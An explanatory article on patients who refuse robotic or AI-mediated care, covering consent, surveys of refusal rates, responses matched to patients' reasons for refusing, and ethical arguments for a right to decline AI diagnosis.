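# Honoring patients who refuse robotic or AI-mediated care

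## Machine care, consent and refusal: the background

Machine care is care in which a robot or an AI system does, directs, records or informs part of the work. Examples include a robot that lifts a care-home resident out of bed and a program that reorders a hospital's queue of X-rays. A refusal is any expression, in words or behavior, that a person does not want the machine to take part or to continue. Medicine has long experience with patients who refuse a treatment, but much less with patients who want the treatment and object to the machine that delivers it.

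In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, was in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. CBS News' *NorCal Man Learns He's Dying From Doctor On Robot Video* reports that his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was with him when a nurse said that a doctor would be making his rounds. A robot then rolled in, and a doctor on its video screen told Quintana that he had no lung left to work with and might not get home. Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear, and the robot could not get to the other side of the bed. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he's dying; hospital defends telemedicine* reports that Wilharm had to repeat the doctor's words to her grandfather. He died two days after he reached the hospital.

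No published account describes anyone asking Quintana or his family whether a video visit would do. According to Wilharm's account in *Robot video-link death diagnosis* (2019), a BBC story published by RNZ, when Quintana's wife arrived and complained, a nurse told her "this is our policy, this is how we do things". The hospital, however, said its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during a remote consultation, while Wilharm remembered "just me and him". The hospital also said that the video visit followed earlier visits by physicians and did not deliver the initial diagnosis, and that it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

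A human doctor did the talking, so AI had not replaced a physician. The family objected to the doctor delivering the news through a machine. The patient's daughter said news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine".

Some doctors defended the practice. Steve Pantilat, who ran palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said that video meetings could be warm and that they reached families who lived too far away to visit. Joel Zivot, an intensive care physician, wrote in Slate that the real problem was that doctors were poorly trained to give bad news, and described a 2 a.m. video call in which a family 200 miles away came to "accept" the arrangement. The ethicists Selinger and Caplan replied in *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology* that the family Zivot described seemed to have had no choice, and that some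 people would feel disrespected by even the kindest doctor on a screen. They wanted hospitals to give each patient a form at admission that explained that staff might use video to discuss a grim prognosis, set out the alternatives and asked for consent.

A form is a poor way to do this. Selinger and Caplan concede that boilerplate is a problem, and a man who arrives by ambulance unable to breathe can't read a form. But their underlying point holds up well against both defenses, because a patient who is happy with video loses almost nothing by being asked first.

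### Five kinds of machine care

In practice, a patient's ability to refuse a machine depends first on whether the patient can tell it is there and whether staff can stop using it for that patient alone.

Robots that touch or move a person are the easiest to notice. A typical example in care homes is the transfer aid, which residents see and feel as it helps staff move them between bed and wheelchair. Staff can leave it out of one resident's care by lifting that resident by hand, though this takes longer and strains their backs. Other robots work around the patient. Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, reports that a Nagoya hospital has tried out a wheeled humanoid, the D1, for carrying dishes. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots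 that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. The caregivers were generally favorable, and more so for logistics and heavy physical work than for tasks that need close personal interaction.

Software that talks with patients may answer a clinic's telephone or run inside an app. Doctronic, for example, is a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start new medicines, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan. If the system approves a renewal, it sends the prescription directly to the pharmacy for $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Patients who type into an app like this usually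 know they are dealing with software, but on the telephone a convincing synthetic voice could pass for a receptionist unless it identifies itself. Removing the software from one patient's care is simple in principle, because a human can answer the call instead, provided that the clinic still employs someone to do so.

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Kaiser Permanente announced in 2024 that it would roll out one, Abridge, across its services. The tool records whole appointments, including mental health sessions, and clinicians must get consent first. *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (The Markup, 2026) reports that several Kaiser clinicians said the consent process does not explain how the information is handled. A patient may see only a phone on the desk. One man sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego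 health system, in late 2025, saying that he learned of a recording only when he read his visit notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). The suit also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). If that is true, the chart is unreliable evidence of what a patient agreed to. Still, the scribe is probably the easiest machine to remove, because the clinician can switch it off and write the note.

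Patients usually can't tell when AI helps diagnose them or plan their treatment. In *Disclosure Without Control*, the physician Ashoo (2026) gives the example of a doctor who enters a patient's history, lab results and imaging into an AI system and asks for possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A doctor who knows that the patient objects can choose not to use the system. Ashoo's other example is a prediction tool that flags patients who are likely to deteriorate. If such a tool runs on every record in the hospital, it is harder to avoid, because it may have no setting for excluding one patient.

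Bed sensors fit best in the same group, since they inform the staff's decisions but do no physical work. In *日本养老照护体系的结构性断裂正在显形*, eldercare columnist 鞠川 (2026) describes devices under the mattress or on the ceiling that track a resident's heart rate and breathing and whether the resident has left the bed. A resident could sleep above one for months without knowing, although staff can unplug it in a moment.

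Office AI schedules appointments, generates billing codes, helps with insurance claims and sorts scans so that radiologists read the urgent ones sooner. Patients see the appointment time or the bill, but not the program behind it. It is unclear what removing this software from one patient's care would mean. If software ranks a hundred scans by urgency and one patient objects, staff can place that patient's scan in the queue by hand, but the other ninety-nine stay in the order the software chose, and the patient's wait still depends on them.

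### What it means to agree, and to refuse

A care home might offer an 84-year-old woman who has moved in after breaking a hip a robot that lifts her from bed to chair. Her clinic might use a telephone agent, a program that calls to ask about her pain and book her appointments, and her doctor might use an AI scribe.

Consent is a patient's free agreement after someone has explained what the machine will do and what the alternatives are. For a lifting robot, staff would discuss the sling, the motor, who stands by while it moves, and how aides would lift her without it. If an aide only announces the lift while fastening the straps, the patient has not consented.

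A clinic whose telephone agent opens each call by stating that it is an automated assistant has given the patient notice, but has not asked for her consent. Under an opt-out rule, the machine runs unless she says no, while under an opt-in rule, it stays off until she says yes. The choice between these rules matters only for patients who say nothing, for example because they are tired, deaf or too polite to object. Lawmakers have used both notice and opt-in rules for AI scribes. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Louisiana requires providers to notify patients when AI records a visit, while Colorado requires written consent before AI records a psychotherapy session.

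Suppose she says no to the lifting robot. A nurse explains that two aides will need to move her by hand, that she may wait longer in the mornings, and that a lift by hand carries its own risk of a fall. If she still says no, she has made an informed refusal, meaning one made after being told what she may lose by it. Her first "no" was already a refusal, and a good reason to stop the robot while the nurse explained.

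Whether her answer settles the matter depends partly on capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice, judged for one decision at one time. While confused by an infection, she might follow a question about the scribe but be unable to weigh the risks of two ways of lifting her. A few days later, with the infection gone, she may manage both. Even if she had a diagnosis of dementia, someone would still have to find out whether she can make this choice today.

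A patient who lacks capacity to decide about being lifted may still show that she is unwilling. She may grip the bed rail when the sling appears, or stiffen and turn her face away. Such signs, from someone who may lack capacity to refuse formally, are called dissent. Staff may still have to move her somehow, but her dissent gives them a reason to stop and look for another way.

Her three answers need not agree. She might turn down the robot, tell the doctor the scribe is fine, and prefer the telephone agent because it never hurries her. Another resident might want the robot because she doesn't want strangers handling her. Treating either woman as "for" or "against" machines would get some of her choices wrong.

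### How common machine care is in late 2026

A widely quoted figure is that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practices. It comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), for which 1,692 physicians answered at least some questions in January and early February. The 81% includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The other 72% said they had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice, up from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. Participation was voluntary, so physicians with an interest in AI may be over-represented.

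Much of this use happens away from the patient. The most common application was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%). Some 19% used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The use of AI also doesn't depend only on individual doctors' choices. Ashoo cites federal data in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. All this may help explain why only 16% of American adults, in a survey Ashoo also cites, said that a provider had ever used AI in their care.

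AI that prescribes is much rarer, and the main example is a pilot in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic signed its agreement in January 2026. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers were to sample about 10% after that. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. By then, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but its only evidence of benefit was anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, according to Manatt Health.

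A newer Utah pilot goes further and lets AI issue first prescriptions, for topical acne treatments. Adults sign up through an app from Nolla Health, and the system chooses only from preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions daily after they are made, and after that physicians check a weekly sample. Nolla argues that the program will reach people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care. Two more pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had approval but had not begun as of early October. These programs are small, and people can refuse Nolla's by not signing up, whereas Quintana had no comparable chance to decline.

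Japan is under pressure to use machines in care because it is short of workers. *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a briefing on care technology from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, estimates that the country will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. Public subsidies favor machines that do heavy work, with a ceiling of 1 million yen for a device that helps with lifting or bathing and 300,000 yen for most others. But care homes have mostly installed bed sensors, which residents may never notice. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), a French news analysis from Actu Alt Plus, reports on a national survey of 8,955 care services in October 2025. In that survey, 66.7% of residential homes used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used robotic transfer aids. Across all types of service, 1.0% used robots that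 converse with residents.

Local figures are similar, though they come from a weaker sample. Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果* drew replies from 1,386 care services, only 16.9% of those contacted. Of the services that replied, 18.6% had introduced care robots, 8.9% had partly introduced them, and 58.2% had none. Among the 382 services with any care robots, only 57 had a lifting robot fully or partly in use.

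Humanoid robots are at the trial stage. Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people, and the startup donut robotics have been experimenting with them since July 2026, and Charm Care is buying 300 million yen of the startup's shares, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release.

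## Estimating who will refuse and why

A care home that lets residents refuse a lifting robot needs enough aides to lift them by hand, and a clinic that lets callers refuse an AI phone agent needs staff to answer the phones. Before introducing the technology, both need a rough estimate of how many patients will refuse it. Surveys show fairly well which uses of AI people mind most, but they predict the number of refusals poorly. Their results depend heavily on the wording, and saying that you would be uncomfortable has no consequences for you.

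### What people tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. It also reports that 63% wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with the say they had, and 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

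Someone who wants more say may only want to be asked, and would then agree, so the 63% doesn't predict how many patients will refuse. The 46% is more useful for planning. A hospital that has had few refusals may have told few patients that their care involves robots or AI, and it should expect more refusals once it starts telling them.

In Pew's survey, White adults were more likely to report little or no say (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic adults (40%), perhaps because they have less control or expect more of it. Pew didn't ask respondents whether they would refuse, so a service shouldn't use these figures to predict which patients will.

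Polls on comfort with AI in health care give widely different results. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four Americans are comfortable with it. A January 2026 SSRS survey of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical center found 42% open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. In a second Pew report, published in October, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). Two weeks later, Gallup reported that over half of US adults would be fine with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override them (described in Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

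Human oversight probably explains some of the difference. But Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, reports that Pew's respondents were uncomfortable with AI diagnosis even with a human involved. A clinician who can overrule the software may reassure people more than one who is merely involved, but this is a guess and not a sound basis for a clinic's staffing decisions.

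Asking staff is no substitute for asking patients. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians in the Gallup research believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the share of patients who said they were.

It is more useful to ask people what they want the service to do. In November 2025 the survey company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults about AI that helps to diagnose patients or choose treatments. *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 54% wanted to be asked for permission each time, 32% wanted only to be told, and 14% wanted neither. A clinic that only tells patients would disappoint about half of these people, including many who would have agreed to the use of AI if asked.

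The polls agree much more on how tasks rank. In Pew's June survey, 81% thought a provider should tell them about AI that makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. Medication seems to be sensitive too. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. A service can use this ranking to decide where to ask first and where to keep the most human staff in reserve.

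### Older people and care robots

For *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) commissioned telephone interviews with 1,211 randomly selected adults across Switzerland in the summer of 2023. Respondents rated four jobs that a robot might do for an older person. A robot that connects the person with family was acceptable to 57.4%, one that does household chores to 49.5%, and one that listens and talks to 28.8%. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents aged 18 to 39 rated the chore robot 3.63 on average, while those aged 65 and over rated it 2.63.

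Acceptance depended mostly on whether respondents thought the robot would be useful. Their belief that robots would reduce the stress of caregiving explained 46% of the variation in acceptance of practical robots and 36% for companion robots. Fear of robots, and fear that they would replace human care, added less than one percentage point in each case. The researchers entered these fears into their model last, so any variation the fears shared with related attitudes had already been attributed to those attitudes. The fears may therefore matter more than these figures suggest.

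The survey's figures are better evidence about Swiss voters than about Swiss care-home residents. Respondents rated robots they had not encountered. The survey also did not cover washing or feeding, and it did not specifically recruit people with dementia or hearing loss, who make up much of a care home's population.

For *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026) interviewed 116 people in Switzerland: 45 older people with an average age of 87, 40 professional caregivers and 31 family caregivers. They showed participants a video of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about 1.2 meters tall that moves on wheels. One older participant refused to watch it. Many people in all three groups thought the very old were "too old" for Pepper, because they had lived their lives without such machines and would find them hard to learn. One man living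 at home said it was foreign to him.

Some interviewees expected the next generation to be more willing. They may be right, but today's 50-year-olds will also face unfamiliar machines when they are 87, so planners shouldn't count on refusals declining as smartphone users age. It also matters whether a prediction comes from the patient or a relative. A son or daughter who predicts that their mother would put Pepper in a corner may know her well, but the mother hasn't refused anything yet.

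Other participants refused only for the time being, because they were healthy and wanted to do things for themselves. One said that if they were given a Pepper, they would take it to someone with dementia. Another had turned down every aid at first, but later had a stairlift and an adjustable bed and wished they had agreed much earlier. Because this kind of refusal reflects the person's needs at the time, staff should record the date and ask again when those needs change, without treating the first answer as a mistake.

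Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2024), in *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, found further reasons in 60 Swiss interviews with 67 people. Participants worried about cost, complicated controls and unreliable devices. A nursing-home resident doubted that a watch would detect a fall if the watch didn't hit the floor. These participants are almost certainly the German-speaking part of the Pepper sample, because the two match group by group and both papers cite the same ethics approval. The study therefore isn't independent support for the Pepper interviews.

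Family duty mattered more than age in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (AboJabel and Abo-Rass, 2025), a study based on interviews with 20 Muslim adults who were caring for a parent. The researchers described a 70-year-old widow whose three children use a robot to help with housework, reminders, entertainment and fetching things. Eighteen of the 20 strongly opposed using a robot for their own parent, even for a few hours, because they saw it as abandoning someone who had raised them. Several would rather hire a caregiver or choose a nursing home, where their parent would at least have people to talk to.

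Yet the same group liked the idea of monitoring sensors, and one daughter had tried to get some, so it would have been wrong to predict from their views on robots that they would refuse all technology. The authors recommend programs to improve caregivers' knowledge of technology and reduce their negative attitudes. Such programs could help a daughter who fears the robot will mix up the pills, but they are unlikely to persuade one who believes that looking after her mother is her own job. The study also did not ask the parents, who may disagree with their children.

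Needing care seems to make people less averse to robots. In Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues' *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023), 1,273 people in the United States imagined living in a nursing home. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or robot caregiver, who brought them a glass of water in one scene and helped them wash in another. Participants rated their comfort from 0 to 6, averaging 4.39 with the human and 3.71 with the robot. But among the 114 who said they needed nursing care, comfort did not differ significantly between the human and the robot in either scene.

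Only 57 care-dependent people read about each caregiver, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the estimated differences for this group were close to zero. Among people who did not need care, the robot lowered comfort by about 0.6 points for washing and 0.9 for the water, and needing care roughly canceled both effects. The result for washing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed age and sex to affect how people responded to robots. The care-dependent group was also unusual, since 84 of the 114 were men and all of them could complete an online questionnaire.

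The study helps reconcile the Swiss findings with experience in care. Older participants were less comfortable with the robot, while participants who needed care were more comfortable with it. People in care homes are often both older and in need of care, so age alone is a poor predictor. The evidence on need is also mixed. Schönmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people in poorer health preferred a human caregiver. They also cite a review which found that studies with real robots tend to report more positive attitudes than studies with imagined ones.

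### What happens after the robot arrives

People who agree to have a robot may not go on using it. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why some people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and useful for them to keep using it. A service that measures acceptance on the first day will therefore overestimate acceptance in the sixth month. However, the study took place in ordinary households, where people who abandoned the robot could do without it, whereas someone who needs lifting out of bed can't do without that help.

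In care homes, staff may reject a robot before residents have much chance to. *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by the anthropologist James Wright, describes his fieldwork in a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro, and the humanoid robot Pepper. Care workers soon stopped using Hug because it was cumbersome to wheel from room to room and cut into their time with residents. When Pepper led exercises, a worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements. One resident became so attached to Paro that she would not eat or go to bed without it, while another kept trying to pull off its fur.

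One home is too few to estimate a refusal rate from, but Wright's account shows how usage figures can mislead. A manager who saw that Hug was idle might conclude that residents disliked it, when it was the staff who did. With Paro, the manager might make the opposite error, because heavy use by one devoted resident could hide several others who wanted it gone.

### What people do when someone asks

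Few studies record what patients do when they face a real choice. Healthcare Dive describes a 2019 experiment in which Boston University researchers offered students a health assessment. Among students offered a doctor, 40% accepted, compared with 26% of those offered a computer. Although 74% declined the computer, 60% declined the doctor, so the machine accounts for only about 14 percentage points of the refusals. Where possible, a pilot should also count how many people decline the same service from a human, to avoid attributing every refusal to the machine.

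Most patients who are asked seem to agree to AI scribes. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors tried to use a scribe 22 times. They abandoned one attempt for hygiene reasons, and the patients consented in the other 21 cases. This is weak evidence of a very low refusal rate, because 21 acceptances in a row would still occur about one time in twenty if 13% of patients objected. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) cites a much larger program at Kaiser Permanente, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused.

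One survey suggests that refusal rates for AI scribes can be low because patients are told little about them. It covered 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, who had already had a visit with an AI scribe. Given a brief description of the tool, 84 consented (81.6%). When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 consented (55.3%), so refusals rose from about 18% to about 45%.

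The 45% is probably too high for a real clinic, since it is easier to say no in a survey than to a doctor who is waiting to start. The participants were also not typical patients, as their average age was 37 and most were college-educated. But Kaiser's figure may understate how many informed patients would refuse, because some of its clinicians told The Markup that the consent process doesn't explain how the information is handled. A service that improves its explanation should expect more refusals and shouldn't treat the increase as a failure.

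Doctors also affect the recorded refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some of the 18 clinicians in Lawrence and colleagues' study relied on a "gut feeling" to pick out patients who wouldn't like the scribe. Physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also chose not to introduce it in some visits. If doctors skip 100 of 1,000 patients because they expect a no, and 18 of the other 900 refuse, the recorded rate is 2%. If 60 of the skipped patients would also have refused, the true rate is 7.8%.

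Some patients also change their minds partway through and ask the doctor to switch the scribe off. Others may agree to the scribe but hold back things the doctor needs to know. In the NYU survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was running, 41% about sexual health and 52% about illicit activity. A clinic that records only a patient's first answer will miss both groups.

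Low use of an AI tool doesn't necessarily mean that patients refused it. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians used a scribe in 1,881 of 10,344 visits, or 18.2%. These figures don't show how many of the other 8,463 visits went without a scribe because the patient refused and how many because the physician preferred to type.

Few published figures show what share of people refuse telephone agents or care-home robots. A company can count the callers who hang up or ask for a person, but some callers hang up for unrelated reasons, such as a crying baby, and some who would rather refuse stay on because they need an appointment. The Japanese figures on transfer aids and bed sensors show what care homes installed, and residents may have had no part in that decision. Until better figures exist, a service that introduces either technology will have to collect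 its own.

### Turning this into a forecast

The expected number of refusals is the number of patients, times the share whom staff will ask, times the share of those asked who will say no. If a clinic has 1,000 scribe visits a month and asks every patient, Kaiser's rate would give at most 5 refusals a month. The NYU rates would give about 184 with a brief explanation and 447 with a full one. This range is too wide to base a staffing plan on, so the clinic has good reason to start small and keep spare staff on hand.

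A pilot should use the same wording and offer the same human alternative that patients will get later. If refusing means a three-week wait, few will refuse, even if they would prefer a human. Wangmo and colleagues warn in their Swiss survey that refusing a robot may one day be possible only for the more privileged. A low refusal rate in a poor neighborhood may already reflect this lack of choice.

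Staff should keep separate counts of patients who accepted, refused at the start, stopped the machine later, or were never asked. A service needs to ask about 460 patients to measure a refusal rate of around 5% to within two percentage points. A single care home is too small to reach that number, so it would do better to ask each resident and plan from the answers.

An estimate of refusals needs to count tasks as well as people. If two of a care home's 40 residents refuse the lifting robot, the refusal rate is 5%. But if each of them moves between bed and chair four times a day, and each lift takes two aides, the home must staff eight two-person lifts every day, several probably at the busiest time of the morning.

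### Matching the response to the reason

Two patients may refuse the same AI scribe for reasons that call for different responses. At UC Davis Health in California, patients' most common concern about scribes was the accuracy of the notes (39%), with privacy and being recorded at 13% each, according to TechTarget. In the NYU survey, 61 of 103 patients did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. Telling those patients that a doctor checks every note would not address their concern about who has their data.

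Wanting human company can even be a reason to accept an AI scribe. In KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*, Eric Boose, a family physician at the Cleveland Clinic, says he uses one so that he can talk with patients face to face without typing. Patients may notice the difference. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 people surveyed after a visit agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. A patient who wants human company may still refuse a companion robot, and switching off its microphone won't address that objection.

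Some people will refuse under any conditions. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* found respondents who opposed the technology regardless of the circumstances, and one NYU patient would never see a doctor who used a for-profit company's scribe. Staff can ask for a reason, since it helps them find a suitable alternative, but they should stop the machine whether or not the patient gives one. The responses in the table are practical suggestions drawn from these studies, and nobody has tested them as a set.

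| Reason for refusing | What may meet it | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Switch off recording, write the note by hand, and explain what happens to anything already stored | Evidence that the notes are accurate |
| Touch | Ask task by task who or what may touch the person; a robot that only fetches things may still be welcome | A promise that the robot is gentle |
| Distrust of accuracy | A clinician who checks the result and can overrule it, or who does the work without AI | A stricter privacy policy |
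| Loss of company | A person who has time to stay and talk, even if a machine does the heavy work | Switching off recording, or a chattier robot |
| Religion or family duty | Room in the schedule for relatives to do the task, or a paid human caregiver | Lessons in how the robot works |
| Bad experience | Stop, find out what went wrong, and offer the machine again only if the person is open to it | Repeating the same offer the next morning |
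| Protest against AI or the company behind it | Care without that product, and a way to complain to someone who can change the policy | New settings on the same product |

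## Deciding which uses of AI a patient may decline

Staff can easily leave only some machines out of a single patient's care, so a service has to decide in advance whether to give patients notice, an opt-out or an opt-in for each use of AI. Most of the ethical debate concerns AI that diagnoses patients or plans their treatment.

### Three arguments for a right to refuse

In 2020 the Danish philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society.

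The argument about preferences is easiest to see in cancer care. A patient may not know whether she would rather have more months or more comfortable ones until she talks with a doctor, and a program that ranks treatments may already favor one answer. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which put length of life ahead of quality of life. Hatherley replies that a doctor who knows this can still discuss the options properly. That seems right, but only if the doctor does know about the program's priorities and has time for the discussion. The argument therefore supports a right to plan treatment with a clinician. It gives little support to a woman who doesn't want software to examine her mammogram, because radiologists don't discuss her values with her before they read it either.

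Bias can do serious harm. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites a widely used algorithm that helped select patients for a program of extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. But a patient could hardly have detected this bias from her own case, and her refusal would have left the algorithm unchanged for everyone else. Hatherley adds that doctors have biases too and don't have to disclose them. Bias is mainly a reason to test and audit the software. It best justifies an individual refusal when nobody has tested the software on people like the patient, because her doctor then can't say how accurate it is for her.

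The argument from society is different because it would hold even if the AI were excellent. A patient might fear that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis, and might not want to contribute to that. On Ploug and Holm's definition, as Hatherley reports it, such a concern is rational if the patient can give a consistent explanation of how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs and treatment, but they have no right to receive care outside it.

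A reply in the same journal in 2020 accepted the right to refuse but rejected this defense of it, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Suppose one patient refuses AI because of concerns about monopolies and another because of her faith. Under the rationality test, a receptionist might have to accept the first refusal and question the second, even though both patients want the same thing. The reply instead bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism.

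This is the better foundation for a service to use, but without a test of reasons every objection counts, and Hatherley's worry about breadth applies again. The reply instead proposes three limits: a doctor need not cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, the cost must not be too high, and one patient's refusal must not deprive others of adequate care. All three depend on the alternative to the AI, so a service should examine that alternative and need not examine the patient's reasons.

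### A second opinion, possibly from another machine

By 2023, Ploug and Holm themselves thought that refusing AI gave patients little protection against bad diagnoses. A patient who refuses AI does nothing to correct its errors and loses its benefits. As AI improves, she will also be more tempted to give up the right to refuse. They proposed adding a right to a second opinion, which would let her have the diagnosis checked and still benefit from AI.

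The second opinion can come from another program instead of a physician. Doctors who use diagnostic software tend to defer to it, a habit known as automation bias, and over time they may lose the skill to judge without it, so their opinions may be less independent than they look. Asking the same program again is useless, because a model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same data, mistakes included. The second program must therefore be substantially independent of the first. Ploug and Holm don't specify what would count as independent, which is a gap because two programs that learned from similar scans could easily miss the same tumor.

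They also argue that patients should have a right to be offered AI when it is likely to produce better results than a doctor, even if no doctor can reconstruct its reasoning. This matters to patients who trust software more than a tired doctor at the end of a shift. Their preference counts too, and a clinic that owns the software shouldn't withhold it because their doctor dislikes it.

A second AI opinion suits a patient who worries about accuracy but doesn't help one who objects to AI as such, for whom the other proposals matter more. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) listed a right to know that AI was involved as the minimum, and also a right to "human only" care. In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues called for patients to have rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to seek a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need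 for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. They also called for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without the person's consent. This might cover software that searches people's public posts for signs of depression.

### Whether patients need to be told at all

A patient can't refuse AI she doesn't know about, but Hatherley argues that clinicians have no ethical duty to tell her they are using it. The argument covers software that informs a clinician's decision, but not machines that deliver treatment, such as surgical robots.

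People often argue for disclosure on the grounds that AI carries risks. Hatherley answers that telling the patient about an unsafe program doesn't make it safer, and that the hospital should fix the program, restrict it or stop using it. Disclosure might even do harm if hospitals use it to blame patients for having accepted the risk.

Another argument for disclosure is that many patients would decide differently if they knew AI was involved. Hatherley responds, borrowing a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing these for each patient. Patients' reactions alone also can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might withdraw consent on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would not be obliged to tell them.

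The strength of this argument depends on how much AI resembles a textbook. The comparison works for a program that suggests five possible diagnoses for a doctor to check, but less well for software that decides whether one radiologist or two will look at a scan, as in the Swedish trial described below, because textbooks don't make such decisions. The example of the gay doctor also involves a person's privacy, which software doesn't have.

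Hatherley asks only whether clinicians do wrong by not telling patients that they use AI, not whether telling them would be wise. A service can therefore accept the argument and still tell patients. Adding a line to an appointment letter takes little effort, and most people in Pew's June survey favored telling patients about AI that makes a diagnosis. There is still a danger of blame-shifting, which a respondent in the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* also raised. A notice should therefore never count as the patient's acceptance of the software's errors.

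### What one woman gives up by refusing

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on what patients give up by refusing AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software determined whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

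Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, counting all cancers that doctors found at screening or before the next screening was due. Very few women who attend have cancer at all, so the added chance of a missed cancer for a woman who refuses AI is far smaller than the 6.7-point difference between the groups.

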